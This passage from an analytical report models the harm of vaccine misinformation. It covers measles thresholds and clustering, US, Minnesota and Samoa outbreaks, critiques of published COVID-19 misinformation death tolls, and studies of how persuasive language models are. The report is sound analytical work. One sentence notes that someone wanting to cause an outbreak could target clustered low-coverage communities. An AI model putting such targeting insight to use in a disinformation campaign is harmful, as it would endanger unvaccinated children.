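| 90% | 87.3% | 1.91 | Dies out early, or infects about 10% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 7.7 | Almost always spreads, and infects about 52% |

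If the effective reproduction number is below 1, each round of infections is smaller on average than the last, and the outbreak ends. An outbreak can grow when the number is above 1, until too few susceptible people are left. The herd immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune to bring the effective number down to 1. With a basic reproduction number of 15, that threshold is 93.3%. Reaching it takes 96.2% vaccination coverage because the vaccine fails in 3% of people.

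Each lost point of coverage raises the effective reproduction number by about 0.15, but the number of cases it adds depends on the starting coverage. In a town of 100,000 people, a fall from 99% to 97% means 2,000 lost vaccinations and only about six more cases each time someone brings the virus in. A fall from 95% to 90% means 5,000 lost vaccinations and, if the virus takes hold, about 7,500 more cases, which more than quadruples the size of the epidemic. That is 1.5 cases per lost vaccination, because the virus also infects people who were already susceptible but would otherwise have escaped it. A fall from 50% to 45% also means 5,000 lost vaccinations, but it enlarges the epidemic by less than a tenth. At that level of coverage, nearly everyone without immunity would catch measles anyway, so each lost vaccination adds about one case.

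The threshold is uncertain. A basic number of 12 would require 94.5% coverage and one of 20 would require 97.9%, so CDC's target of 95% is enough only if the true number is near the bottom of that range. Chance also affects the size of outbreaks. Even at an effective number of 1.18, most imported cases lead to few or no further cases. CDC reports that most American outbreaks involve six people or fewer, usually in one household.

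### How clustering defeats a good average

People don't mix evenly, and parents who refuse vaccines often live near each other or choose the same schools. Suppose a county has 20 schools of equal size and 97% coverage. If every school is at 97%, the effective reproduction number is 0.89 in each and outbreaks die out. Average coverage would also be 97% if 19 schools were at 99.5% and one was at 50%. If pupils mixed only within their own school, the effective reproduction number at the school with 50% coverage would be 7.7, and a single case could infect nearly every susceptible pupil there.

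Researchers who mapped kindergarten vaccination in Texas found that rates differed widely between schools in the same county, according to CIDRAP's *State, county MMR vaccination data mask wide disparities in school uptake*. The 2025 measles outbreak in West Texas infected 762 people, put 99 in hospital and killed two children.

A nonmedical exemption lets a child attend school without the required vaccines because of the parents' religious or personal beliefs. In the median US county, the share of kindergartners with one rose from 0.6% at the start of the 2010s to 3.1% in the 2023–24 school year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nonmedical vaccine exemptions on the rise*. KRDO reports that in Spartanburg County, South Carolina, the centre of a large outbreak, the share of children with exemptions rose from 2% in 2014 to nearly 8% in 2024.

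Contagion Live's *Nonmedical Vaccine Exemptions Linked to County Measles Outbreaks* (2026) describes a study by Ahmed, Kayani and Yang, published in November 2026, that compared exemptions, MMR coverage and measles in 1,914 counties across 30 states. Sixty-six of the counties (3.4%) had at least three measles cases in 2025, which the researchers used as a proxy for an outbreak. Each additional percentage point of exemptions was associated with 16% higher odds of an outbreak, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 24%. At that rate, five more points would roughly double a county's chance of an outbreak, from about 3.4% to 7%. Average MMR coverage was not associated with outbreaks once the model included exemptions.

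Coverage may still matter despite this result. Exemptions lower coverage, so including both in a model tests only whether coverage predicts anything more among counties with the same exemption rate. The researchers give two possible explanations for the result, which are clustering and differences in how accurately counties measure the two figures. Children whose parents share a belief are more likely to be in the same classroom, whereas some children without a recorded vaccination may have just missed an appointment or lost their paperwork, and those children are probably scattered around the county.

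The design can't establish cause. Three cases in a county may be unrelated, some counties search for measles more thoroughly than others, and 66 outbreaks is a small sample. When the researchers accounted for exemption rates in neighbouring counties, the increase in odds per point fell from 16% to 12%. Exemption records also miss some refusals. Gromis and Liu (2021) report in *Spatial Clustering of Vaccine Exemptions on the Risk of a Measles Outbreak* that when California abolished nonmedical exemptions in 2016, overall coverage rose but so did medical exemptions.

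If clustering is the right explanation, a vaccination lost to persuasion does more harm on average than one lost to a practical obstacle such as lack of transport, because a false story that circulates among neighbours can lower uptake where it is already low. *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era* (Kumar and Lo, 2026) argues that health authorities should concentrate on the places at greatest risk. Someone who wanted to cause an outbreak could choose the same places, so a threat model should specify which community the campaign targets.

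### Projections of falling US coverage

*Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US* (Kiang, Bubar, Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) simulates the US population over a 25-year period. Each simulated person has an age, a state of residence, a vaccination status and a level of immunity. Travellers bring infections in from abroad, and the model tracks their spread within each state.

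| Change in MMR vaccination | Measles cases over 25 years | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% increase | 5,800 | 3,100 to 19,400 |
| No change | 851,300 | 381,300 to 1.3 million |
| 10% decline | 11.1 million | 10.1 to 12.1 million |
| 50% decline in all routine childhood vaccination | 51.2 million | 49.7 to 52.5 million |

The number of cases changed most sharply near the threshold. Compared with no change in vaccination, a 5% increase cut cases by a factor of almost 150, and a 10% decline multiplied them by 13. A 50% decline produced less than five times as many cases as the 10% decline. With vaccination unchanged, measles became endemic in 83% of simulations, after 20.9 years on average, and caused about 2,550 deaths. With a 50% decline, measles, rubella, polio and diphtheria together caused 159,200 deaths.

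Several of the assumptions make these numbers too low. Savchuk reports that the researchers chose a basic reproduction number of 12 as a conservative value, used average coverage from 2004 to 2023 as the current level, and assumed that no infections cross state lines. The model also leaves out the tendency of unvaccinated people to mix with each other, which probably makes its estimates too low when coverage is high. Other assumptions make the numbers too high. AJMC (2025) notes that the model leaves out vaccination campaigns in response to outbreaks and changes in people's behaviour. Parents often change their minds about vaccination when they see measles on the local news, and 11 million cases would get heavy news coverage.

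The projections give a rough value for the formula's cases per lost vaccination. The US has about 3.6 million births a year, or 90 million in 25 years. A 10% decline from current coverage of about 92% would mean roughly 8.3 million fewer vaccinations and 10.2 million more cases, or about 1.2 cases per lost vaccination. A fall from 5% above current coverage to the current level would mean about 4.1 million fewer vaccinations and 845,000 more cases, or 0.2 per lost vaccination. An assessor who used the first value for a country still near the threshold would overstate the harm sixfold.

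### The United States in 2025 and 2026

American measles cases have risen steeply since that study appeared.

| Year | Confirmed cases | Patients in hospital | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 285 | 114 (40%) | 0 |
| 2025 | 2,289 | 243 (11%) | 3 |
| 2026, to 3 December | 6,943 | 775 (11%) | 12 |

These figures come from the CDC, and Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) gives the latest hospital count. About 97% of this year's patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that state health departments count at least 15 deaths in 2026, nine of them in Pennsylvania. Officials are still standardizing the definition of a measles death, so the CDC and state counts may move closer together.

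On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status, which the US had held since 2000. A country loses the status when the same strain circulates for 12 months or more (Contagion Live, *It's Official*, 2026). To regain it, the US must submit a corrective plan and then go at least 12 months without endemic transmission.

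The decision came 19 months after Kiang and colleagues projected that measles would take about two decades, on average, to become endemic. Their simulations varied widely, and their definition of endemic measles may differ from PAHO's, but the early date fits the view that the model was too optimistic about high coverage. Parkinson reports that 95% of this year's cases belong to identified outbreaks, a pattern clustering would produce.

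Misinformation accounts for an unknown share of these cases. MMR coverage among kindergartners fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, leaving about 280,000 of them at risk, compared with roughly 177,000 at the old coverage. Lo attributes the decline to disrupted health services during the pandemic, general vaccine fatigue, distrust and misinformation. Immunity gaps can also arise without anyone refusing a vaccine. *Importation-Driven Measles Resurgence and the Fragility of Elimination, Japan, 2024–2026* traces much of the country's measles resurgence since 2024 to age groups that past changes in vaccination policy left unprotected.

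### Minnesota in 2017

In the 2000s, Somali parents in Minneapolis noticed that many of their children were in special education classes for autism. Campaigners, including Andrew Wakefield, met families and told them that MMR could be the cause. Among Minnesota children of Somali descent, the share vaccinated against measles by age two fell from 92% in 2004 to 42% in 2014. In 2017 measles infected 75 people in the state, most of them unvaccinated Somali-American children. About a third went to hospital and none died.

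Access to clinics does not explain the fall well. Somali children had slightly higher coverage than other Minnesota children in 2004, and coverage among the others stayed close to 90% while coverage among Somali children collapsed. As in the difference-in-differences studies described earlier, other families in the same state serve as the unexposed group. The fear of autism began with something parents had seen, so some would probably have worried about vaccines without any campaign. The campaigners repeatedly gave parents a false explanation for what they had seen.

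The outbreak started when it did because someone brought the measles virus into the community. Investigators never identified that person, and the first known patient had not travelled. An earlier outbreak in the same community, in 2011, began with a child who had caught measles in Kenya. If vaccination coverage had not been low, each importation would probably have caused only a handful of cases.

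The outbreak was small compared with the number of lost vaccinations. If 1,000 children of Somali descent were born in the state each year, a figure chosen for illustration, a steady fall in the vaccination rate over ten years would have meant about 2,750 fewer vaccinations, or about 37 for each case in 2017. The simple epidemic calculation leaves out the response by health workers, who traced contacts, kept exposed children out of childcare and vaccinated thousands of people. But children who were still unvaccinated after the outbreak remained at risk, so the 2017 cases are only part of the harm.

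### Samoa in 2019

After two children died from wrongly prepared MMR vaccine in July 2018, the Samoan government suspended the MMR programme and did not resume it until about April 2019. During those months, parents could not get their children the vaccine at a public clinic, regardless of what they had read on Facebook.

The suspension alone could account for most of the fall in the 2018 figures, leaving little to attribute to online campaigners. First-dose coverage was about 74% in 2017, already far below the threshold. Giving the vaccine for only half of 2018 would have cut coverage to about 37%, even if no parent had changed their mind. Published estimates for that year are 31% to 34%. The calculation is rough, because coverage doesn't fall in exact proportion to the time a vaccine is unavailable.

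Their influence is more plausible in 2019, when clinics had the vaccine again and many parents stayed away. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who then led an American anti-vaccine group and is now US health secretary, visited Samoa that June, and critics have blamed the visit for the outbreak. He denies responsibility. The visit came too late to affect the 2018 figures, but it could have slowed the recovery in vaccination. Fear after the two deaths and weak efforts to bring families back also kept parents away.

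A traveller from New Zealand, which had a large outbreak, probably brought the virus to Samoa around August 2019. Tonga and Fiji also had measles in the following months, but both had high vaccination coverage and neither recorded a death. This comparison shows that low coverage made the Samoan outbreak so deadly, but not who was responsible for the low coverage.

In November the government declared an emergency and made vaccination compulsory. It closed offices and roads for two days in December while vaccination teams went door to door, and coverage reached about 95% by the end of the month. Most of the families who had missed the vaccine accepted it when teams brought it to their homes during an epidemic, which suggests few had firmly decided against it.

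Of roughly 5,700 people who caught measles in Samoa, 83 died, most of them small children. That is about 15 deaths per 1,000 cases, compared with about two in the US in 2026. Hospitals were overwhelmed, and some families tried other remedies first. Campaigners promoted vitamins as a treatment, so misinformation may have caused deaths among children who were already ill. Counting only lost vaccinations would leave out these deaths.

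### Estimating harm per lost vaccination

An assessor can divide the last factor of the formula into two parts:

**Expected harm per lost vaccination = extra infections per lost vaccination × harm per infection**

The number of extra infections per lost vaccination is the number expected at the lower coverage minus the number expected at the higher coverage, divided by the number of vaccinations lost. It includes infections in people other than those who missed the vaccine. It depends on local coverage, how clustered unvaccinated people are, how often travellers bring the virus in, and how quickly officials respond.

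Recent American data give a low estimate of measles cases per lost vaccination. If kindergarten coverage fell steadily over the six years to 2025–26, about 360,000 more children started school unvaccinated than would have at the old rate. There were 9,232 measles cases in 2025 and 2026 together. Even if the decline in coverage caused all of them, that would be about 0.03 cases per lost vaccination so far. These children may still catch measles later, so the long-run figure must be higher unless they get vaccinated.

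| Basis | Extra cases per lost vaccination | Deaths per 1,000 cases | Lost vaccinations per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cases so far | 0.03 | 1 | About 33,000 |
| Long-run projection near the threshold | 0.2 | 2 | 2,500 |
| Long-run projection after a 10% decline | 1.2 | 3 | About 280 |

The death rates cover CDC's estimate of one to three deaths per 1,000 infected children, cited in Rozansky's *U.S. loses measles elimination status* (2026). The 2026 figures fall inside that range, at 1.7 per 1,000 by CDC's count and 2.2 by the states'. 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) reports that PAHO had confirmed 82 deaths among 58,213 cases across the Americas by mid-November, or 1.4 per 1,000. Unreported mild cases make such rates look too high.

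For a rich country near the threshold, one death per 2,500 permanently lost vaccinations is a reasonable central value, and the other two rows give the ends of the range. If 11% of patients go to hospital, the central value implies one admission per 45 lost vaccinations, far more than the one in 500 in the hypothetical example at the start. The Italian hospital estimates would imply about one admission per missed vaccination, several times more than the highest of these projections.

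Hospital figures need careful interpretation because admission practices vary. CDC reports that 40% of patients were hospitalized in 2024, some of them for isolation, while the projections by Kiang and colleagues assume about 20%. Deaths are a more consistent measure, but most outbreaks have so few that one or two can change the death rate a lot.

The central value needs adjusting for the threat model. A campaign that prevents 200 vaccinations spread across a country would cause an expected 0.08 deaths. If all 200 were in one community that already had low coverage, the top of the range would fit better and give about 0.7 deaths. In a place with Samoa's death rate, the figure would be several times higher still. A delayed vaccination should count roughly in proportion to the time at risk, though a delay in early childhood leaves the child unprotected at a dangerous age. By mid-November, 17%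 of American measles patients under five had gone to hospital this year, compared with 11% of all patients.

### Why a pandemic rollout is different

An unvaccinated American child may go decades without being exposed to measles. In a pandemic the virus is already everywhere, so someone who refuses a vaccine will probably be exposed within months. The calculation can then leave out the chance that the virus is imported, but it depends much more on the person's own risk of dying, which for COVID-19 rose steeply with age.

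Suppose half of unvaccinated people will catch COVID-19 within a year and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths. If the infection kills one in 100 unvaccinated people in their sixties and one in 10,000 in their twenties, there will be one extra death for about every 220 refusals in the older group and every 22,000 in the younger. These values are illustrative, but a hundredfold difference between age groups is realistic. An assessor who knows how many people refused the vaccine but not how old they were can't estimate the number of deaths with much precision.

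Infections passed on to others add less to the harm of refusing a COVID-19 vaccine than to the harm of refusing a measles vaccine. COVID-19 vaccines reduced transmission only partly and temporarily, so no level of coverage could keep the virus out, as high coverage can with measles. Refusals later in the pandemic also did less harm, because previous infection had given many unvaccinated people some protection.

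The harm from a lost vaccination depends on timing and supply. A two-month delay just before a winter wave can be as dangerous as a permanent refusal in a quiet season. When doses are scarce, a dose that one person refuses goes to the next person in the queue, so the total number of vaccinations may not fall. If the person who refuses is 25 and the next in line is 70, the refusal could even save lives.

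The published American estimate is that anti-vaccine tweets caused 14,000 refusals. With the illustrative values above, and enough doses for everyone, those refusals would cause about 63 deaths if everyone who refused was in their sixties, but probably one or none if they were all in their twenties.

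## Checking published totals of deaths and costs

Published totals for the damage done by COVID-19 misinformation run from hundreds of deaths to hundreds of thousands. Before using one in a threat model, an assessor should find out what the researchers counted, what they compared it with, and which step they assumed instead of measuring. Five widely quoted figures give very different answers:

| Published figure | What it counts | Compared with | What it takes for granted |
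|---|---|---|---|
| 319,000 US deaths | Deaths that vaccination could have prevented | Every adult vaccinated | Nothing about misinformation, which the study did not examine |
| 2,800 deaths and C$300 million in Canada | Simulated deaths and hospital costs | Nobody thinks COVID-19 is a hoax or exaggerated | Everyone who drops that belief gets vaccinated as soon as possible |
| $50 million to $300 million a day in the US | A share of the harm from all voluntary nonvaccination | No misinformation | The share is 5% to 30% |
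| 45,000 US deaths in 2021 | Simulated deaths | No misinformation | The hesitancy linked to misinformation disappears with it |
| 800 deaths worldwide | Methanol poisonings, nearly all in Iran | Not stated | Every victim drank because of a rumour |

### Deaths among unvaccinated Americans

Researchers at Brown University and Microsoft estimated that full vaccination of American adults could have prevented 318,981 of the 641,305 COVID-19 deaths between January 2021 and April 2022, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Vaccination Could Have Prevented Half of U.S. COVID-19 Deaths, Research Model Suggests* (2022). Those preventable deaths include people who believed false stories about the vaccine, but also people who couldn't take time off work, thought they were at low risk, or had distrusted doctors for decades. Yet Public News Service (2024) reports that misinformation contributed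 to an estimated 300,000 preventable deaths, which most readers would take as the number of deaths it caused.

In *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States*, Jia, Hanage and colleagues (2023) used more detailed data. For each week and age group, they subtracted the death rate among vaccinated adults from the rate among unvaccinated adults, then multiplied the difference by the number of unvaccinated people. They estimated 232,000 preventable deaths (uncertainty range 214,000 to 250,000) between 30 May 2021 and 3 September 2022. Their total is lower than the other study's 319,000 mainly because their count starts five months later. Both studies imply about 20,000 preventable deaths a month up to April 2022.

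Science Feedback's *Complete vaccine coverage in the U.S. could have prevented almost a quarter* gives a third estimate, 234,000 preventable deaths by March 2022. That is a quarter of all American COVID-19 deaths up to then, while the Brown figure is half of the deaths since January 2021. The fractions differ partly because Science Feedback's total includes deaths from 2020, when almost nobody could get a vaccine.

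For a threat model, these totals are most useful as a rough upper bound. Misinformation that worked by discouraging vaccination can't have caused more deaths than nonvaccination did. The bound is inexact because Jia and colleagues left out infections that unvaccinated people passed on, and could not adjust for differences in health, caution or previous infection.

To turn the upper limit into an estimate, an assessor needs to know what share of refusals misinformation caused in each age group. About 59% of the preventable deaths were among people aged 65 or over, and only 13% were among people under 50. If misinformation caused a tenth of refusals in every age group, it would account for about 23,000 of the 232,000 deaths. The number would be far lower if misinformation mostly persuaded younger people.

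### The Canadian estimate

The Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) is easier to check than most such estimates because an appendix explains its method. An expert panel simulated a million people who matched Canada's population aged 12 and over, and followed them week by week from March to November 2021. About 85% were willing to get vaccinated. The panel divided the rest equally into reluctant people and refusers, each group representing about 2.1 million Canadians.

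In an August 2021 poll, 34% of people reluctant to get vaccinated and 73% of those who refused agreed that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated. The panel then reran the simulation assuming that nobody held that belief and that everyone who had held it would accept the vaccine. In this simulation, 2.35 million more people got vaccinated, deaths fell by 2,800 (35%), and hospital costs fell by C$299 million.

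The poll could not show what these people had read or whether they would have accepted the vaccine without it. Some had probably decided against vaccination first and adopted the belief afterwards. Others may have meant only that the danger to someone of their own age was exaggerated. The panel says that its model assumes a causal effect without establishing one. It cites Loomba's trial among its evidence, but that trial found only a six-point fall in firm intentions. The simulated effect is far stronger because every believer in the model becomes willing to be vaccinated.

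Scaling the results in proportion shows how much depends on that assumption.

| Share of believers who would otherwise have accepted the vaccine | Extra vaccinations | Deaths | Hospital costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the panel's assumption) | 2,350,000 | 2,800 | C$299 million |
| 50% | 1,175,000 | 1,400 | C$150 million |
| 25% | 588,000 | 700 | C$75 million |
| 6% | 141,000 | 170 | C$18 million |

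None of these shares was measured. The last row uses the six points from Loomba's trial, which is probably too low for people who had absorbed months of misinformation. The panel tested the sensitivity of its results by varying inputs such as infections, vaccination rates and hospital costs by 10%, and the results stayed within about 10% of the average. The panel never varied the causal share, so this narrow range leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

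A further problem with the simulation is that its scenarios speed up the vaccination campaign as well as raising acceptance. In the baseline, people got vaccinated at the pace Canada actually managed, while in the scenarios every willing person got a dose as soon as one was available. The panel acknowledges that some doses went unused in the spring of 2021 because of logistics and limited capacity, but the scenarios fill spare appointments anyway. The faster pace probably explains the results of another scenario, in which everyone accepted the vaccine. It added 4.3 million vaccinations, nearly twice as many as the first scenario, but prevented only 3,000 deaths, about 7% more.

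Some of the 2,800 deaths may therefore be due to slow delivery to people who already wanted the vaccine. A scenario with the faster campaign and unchanged beliefs would show how many, but all three of the panel's scenarios also changed beliefs. The proportional table has the same flaw, so even its lower rows may be too high.

Other omissions push the estimate down. The simulation leaves out the infections that extra vaccinations would have prevented in other people, and official counts missed some deaths. The costs exclude doctors' fees, lost wages and long COVID. The panel calls its estimate conservative for such reasons, but it is conservative only about the harm from the disease, not about the effect of misinformation. Global News' *COVID misinformation led to at least 2,800 deaths in Canada* (2023) presented the assumed cause as a finding in its headline, and "at least" made the figure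 sound like a minimum.

### The Johns Hopkins range

In 2021 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security estimated that misinformation and disinformation about COVID-19 vaccines were costing the United States $50 million to $300 million a day. Epidemiology Monitor's *Hopkins Center Makes Visible The Harms And Costs Of Bad Information* describes the calculation. The Center put the harm from all voluntary nonvaccination at $1 billion a day or more, and assumed that 5% to 30% of it came from false information. Applying those percentages to $1 billion gives the published range.

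The width of the range comes entirely from the assumed share. If the true share were 1%, the cost would be $10 million a day, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. An assessor who enters the dollar range in a threat model is relying on someone else's guess about the share, which is the quantity the model needs.

The Center also estimated that false information had left 2 million to 12 million people unvaccinated. WBBJ's *Docs debunk vaccine myths, discuss misinformation challenges* reports the corresponding deaths as 15 to 90 a day in summer 2021. If that range was calculated from the same 5% to 30%, all voluntary nonvaccination was causing about 300 deaths a day.

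*Vaccine Misinformation and the First Amendment* says that as many as 12 million people may have gone without the vaccine because of misinformation, resulting in an estimated 300 deaths a day. The estimate may rest on a different calculation, but the figures appear to combine the top of the Center's range for the number of people who refused because of misinformation with the 300 daily deaths from every kind of refusal. If so, the article overstates even the Center's highest estimate of deaths from misinformation more than threefold.

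A daily cost should also state the period it covers. In January 2024, Public News Service was still reporting a cost of up to $300 million a day since 2021. At $300 million a day, the total from May 2021 to January 2024 would be almost $300 billion. But deaths from nonvaccination fell steeply as the pandemic changed. Estimates by Jia and colleagues imply about 760 preventable deaths a day between June and early December 2021, and about 90 a day in the summer of 2022.

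### A newer American total

In *Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines Cost the United States $2 Billion from Hospitalizations*, Higgins, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimate that misinformation caused 2.3 million cases, 66,000 hospital admissions and 45,000 avertable deaths in 2021. They compared a simulation of 2021 as it happened with scenarios that removed misinformation. They based the estimates on how common misinformation and hesitancy were in each state and age group, according to a conference abstract of the same study, *Cost of Vaccine Misinformation on the US Healthcare System*.

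That is broadly the Canadian approach, which also has to assume what share of misinformed people would otherwise have got vaccinated. The published range for deaths is 40,800 to 50,000. Halving that share would cut the central estimate to roughly 22,500, far below the published range, so the range can't include much uncertainty about causation.

The ratio of deaths to hospital admissions also looks odd, and checking it takes a minute and requires no access to the model. There are about two deaths for every three admissions, whereas the Canadian simulation has about one for every five. Unless it was very common for people to die of COVID-19 without reaching a hospital, the model has either too many deaths or too few admissions. If it has too few admissions, the $2 billion in hospital costs is also too low.

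*Protecting vaccine confidence*, a paper on national immunisation programmes, already cites the 45,000 deaths and the $2 billion without the assumptions behind them. The figures appear under a heading that says confidence has "a measurable cost", although they come from a simulation.

### The methanol poisonings in Iran

Belief in a false remedy leads to injury much more directly when the remedy is itself a poison. In early 2020, messages in Persian spread a British tabloid's story about a teacher who said he had beaten the coronavirus with whisky and honey. Others seem to have reasoned that if alcohol kills the virus on hands, it would also kill it in the body. Alcohol is illegal for most Iranians, so many bought it from bootleggers, some of whom sold industrial methanol after bleaching out the warning dye. Even small amounts of methanol can blind or kill.

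Iran's coroner's authority counted 728 deaths from alcohol poisoning between 20 February and 7 April 2020, compared with 66 in the whole previous year. The health ministry counted 525, but an adviser said that about 200 more people had died outside hospital, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. At the previous year's rate, about nine people would have died in those seven weeks. The excess is therefore around 720 deaths, and any other plausible estimate of the usual number would not change it much.

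The role of the rumour is less certain. It clearly played a part in at least one case, in which a five-year-old boy lost his sight after his parents gave him methanol to protect him from the virus. But a death certificate for methanol poisoning doesn't record why the person drank. Some of the dead were presumably regular drinkers whose usual supplier had switched to methanol, perhaps because demand for hand sanitiser had made ethanol scarce. The period also included the Persian new year, when people hold parties. In 2018, a methanol outbreak in Iran killed dozens of people without any rumour about a virus. The rumour killed about 360 people if it caused half of the excess deaths in 2020, and about 140 if it caused a fifth.

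The figure of 800 deaths worldwide comes from a study of COVID-19 rumours in 87 countries, published by Islam and colleagues in August 2020. News reports presented it as a global toll of coronavirus misinformation. The researchers had cited the 800 deaths, along with 5,876 hospital admissions, as an example of the harm from one myth, that strong alcohol cures the infection. They had not added up cases from the 87 countries. Both numbers are close to Iran's own totals, which were still rising in late April. The 800 is therefore too high as a count of people killed by the alcohol rumour if many victims drank for other reasons. It could also be far too low as a worldwide total for all COVID-19 misinformation, because it leaves out every other false claim.

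An assessor can't apply the Iranian death rate to other countries. In a country where shops sell safe spirits, the same rumour would mostly have made people drunk. A threat model for false remedies should therefore specify what people are likely to swallow and where they would get it.

### The dispute over how much harm misinformation does

In June 2024, Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan, Duncan Watts and colleagues argued in *Nature* that public debate exaggerates the harms of online misinformation. They reviewed research showing that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that much of the exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who already want it. They also disputed that recommendation algorithms are mainly responsible. They asked platforms to concentrate on the most heavily exposed users, among whom they thought harm was most likely, and called for more research outside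 the United States and Western Europe.

In the same issue, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues took the opposite side in a comment that was mostly about elections and democracy. They replied to the sceptics at greater length in *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (*American Psychologist*, 2025), which argues that misinformation is fairly common under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that experiments and other studies show it affects important beliefs and behaviour.

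Much of the disagreement about the quantity of misinformation comes from how people define it. In the Facebook study, which Watts co-wrote, flagged falsehoods made up only 0.3% of views of vaccine-related links, as Budak's side would expect. Unflagged skeptical stories had a far larger estimated effect, which supports Ecker's side if misleading but accurate headlines count as misinformation. People can therefore accept all of the Facebook results and still disagree about whether misinformation is a big problem.

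Exposure data can show that the average person sees little false content, but not that the harm is small. Suppose a million parents view false posts a million times in total, and 10,000 of the parents account for 800,000 of the views. Those parents average 80 views each, while the rest average about one view for every five parents. If the heavily exposed parents had all refused vaccines already, the posts may change almost nothing. If some were undecided and their children attend the same few schools, the posts could cause a measles outbreak even if they barely show up in national data.

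The evidence on Ecker's side has different limits. Experiments show that false claims change beliefs, and the natural experiments on vaccination make some effect on behaviour likely, but neither shows that the total national harm is large. Adding up effects across millions of people requires the same assumptions about repetition, audience and whether people act on their beliefs that make the published death tolls uncertain.

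The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, by van der Linden and colleagues, treats health misinformation as a serious problem but says that experts disagree on how to define it and how many people regularly see it. It cites two meta-analyses that found small effects of conspiracy beliefs on behaviour. Two of the seven people who wrote it, Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, also signed the *Nature* comment with Ecker, so the statement is a useful guide to the evidence but not an independent assessment of the dispute.

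Altman (2026), in *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think*, writes that only "a sliver of the public" are hard-core refusers who believe vaccine myths. He grants that a lie occasionally spreads widely when an influential person and the media amplify it, such as the false claim that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels", which 41% of Americans believed. A small number of firm believers fits Budak's account of a fringe. We can infer less from it about people who are unsure, and a parent may put off an appointment without firmly believing a myth.

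For the ethical and practical reasons described earlier, researchers haven't run large trials to test whether misinformation reduces vaccination. Sceptics sometimes point out that no trial has shown a reduction, but without large trials, that would be true whether a false post prevented one vaccination in a thousand or none at all. The lack of trial evidence therefore doesn't count against an effect, and it doesn't support claims that the effect is large either.

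Researchers can ethically test the opposite change by countering misinformation and checking whether more people get vaccinated. Ruggeri (2024), in *Behavioural interventions to reduce vaccine hesitancy driven by misinformation on social media*, calls the effects of anti-vaccine campaigns during the pandemic "undeniable", but a search for such tests found only 30 studies with real-world behavioural outcomes. Of these, 11 had external validation, and several of the 11 relied on participants' own reports of being vaccinated.

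Only one of the 11 named misinformation on social media as the type of hesitancy it addressed. In that randomised trial, pregnant women in the United States got access to a website with vaccine information and interactive features, and their babies later spent fewer days behind on their vaccines. The site also gave parents ordinary information they might simply have lacked, so the trial can't show how much misinformation had contributed to the delay.

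## Estimating what AI adds to persuasion

Most of the evidence so far concerns claims that people wrote themselves. AI might change each person's mind more than a human writer would, which would raise the formula's middle factor. An assessor can express the difference as a multiplier:

**Persuasion multiplier = change caused by AI-made content ÷ change caused by human-made content**

If months of human-made skeptical content lower a parent's probability of vaccinating by 0.2 percentage points, a multiplier of 1.5 turns that into 0.3 points. A multiplier of 1 means AI adds nothing per exposure.

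How much AI adds to persuasion depends on how someone uses the model. It can write one article for thousands of readers, or it can converse with one person at a time and adapt to what that person types.

### Articles and posts written by AI

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven experiments that compared AI directly with human persuaders, covering 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily have produced. Judging by the reported significance level, the true average difference probably lies between about −0.04 and 0.08. If a human-written message moves opinion by 0.2 standard deviations, using AI would multiply that effect by between 0.8 and 1.4, with a central value of 1.1.

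Results varied widely around the average, and chance would not explain about three-quarters of that variation. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and all seven tested older models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4). Two of the seven tested pro-vaccination messages written by GPT-3, but participants only rated how effective the messages seemed, which is a poor guide to whether anyone changed their mind.

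The multiplier also depends on who would otherwise do the writing. Some of the human persuaders in these experiments had a financial incentive to succeed. A small group that writes badly, or doesn't speak its audience's language, could gain much more from a model than a state agency with professional writers.

A model can also write a message for one particular reader. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 903 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then talked with GPT-5.2, which argued against the theory, while others read a single message that the model had written in reply to their reasons. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale and the single message lowered it by 10.3. The message therefore had about 79% of the conversation's effect (uncertainty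 range 58% to 101%).

That result suggests a live conversation is about 1.3 times as persuasive as a tailored message. But the model could tailor the message only because each participant had explained their beliefs first. Someone who posts an article in a Facebook group doesn't have that information about most readers.

In an earlier experiment with GPT-4, the same researchers tested what made the conversations persuasive. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the fall in belief shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8. Neither halving the length of the replies nor warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds made a detectable difference. The researchers suggest that people might persuade equally well if they could supply comparable evidence. Anti-vaccine campaigners have been collecting arguments for decades, so a model may add less to their persuasiveness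 than to a newcomer's.

### Live conversations about politics

Two large studies in 2025 found that models can change political opinions in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 19 models, and Lin and colleagues tested 12 models in conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The newest models in either study were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Both teams found that the models persuaded people mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence, and Hackenburg's team found that personalisation added little.

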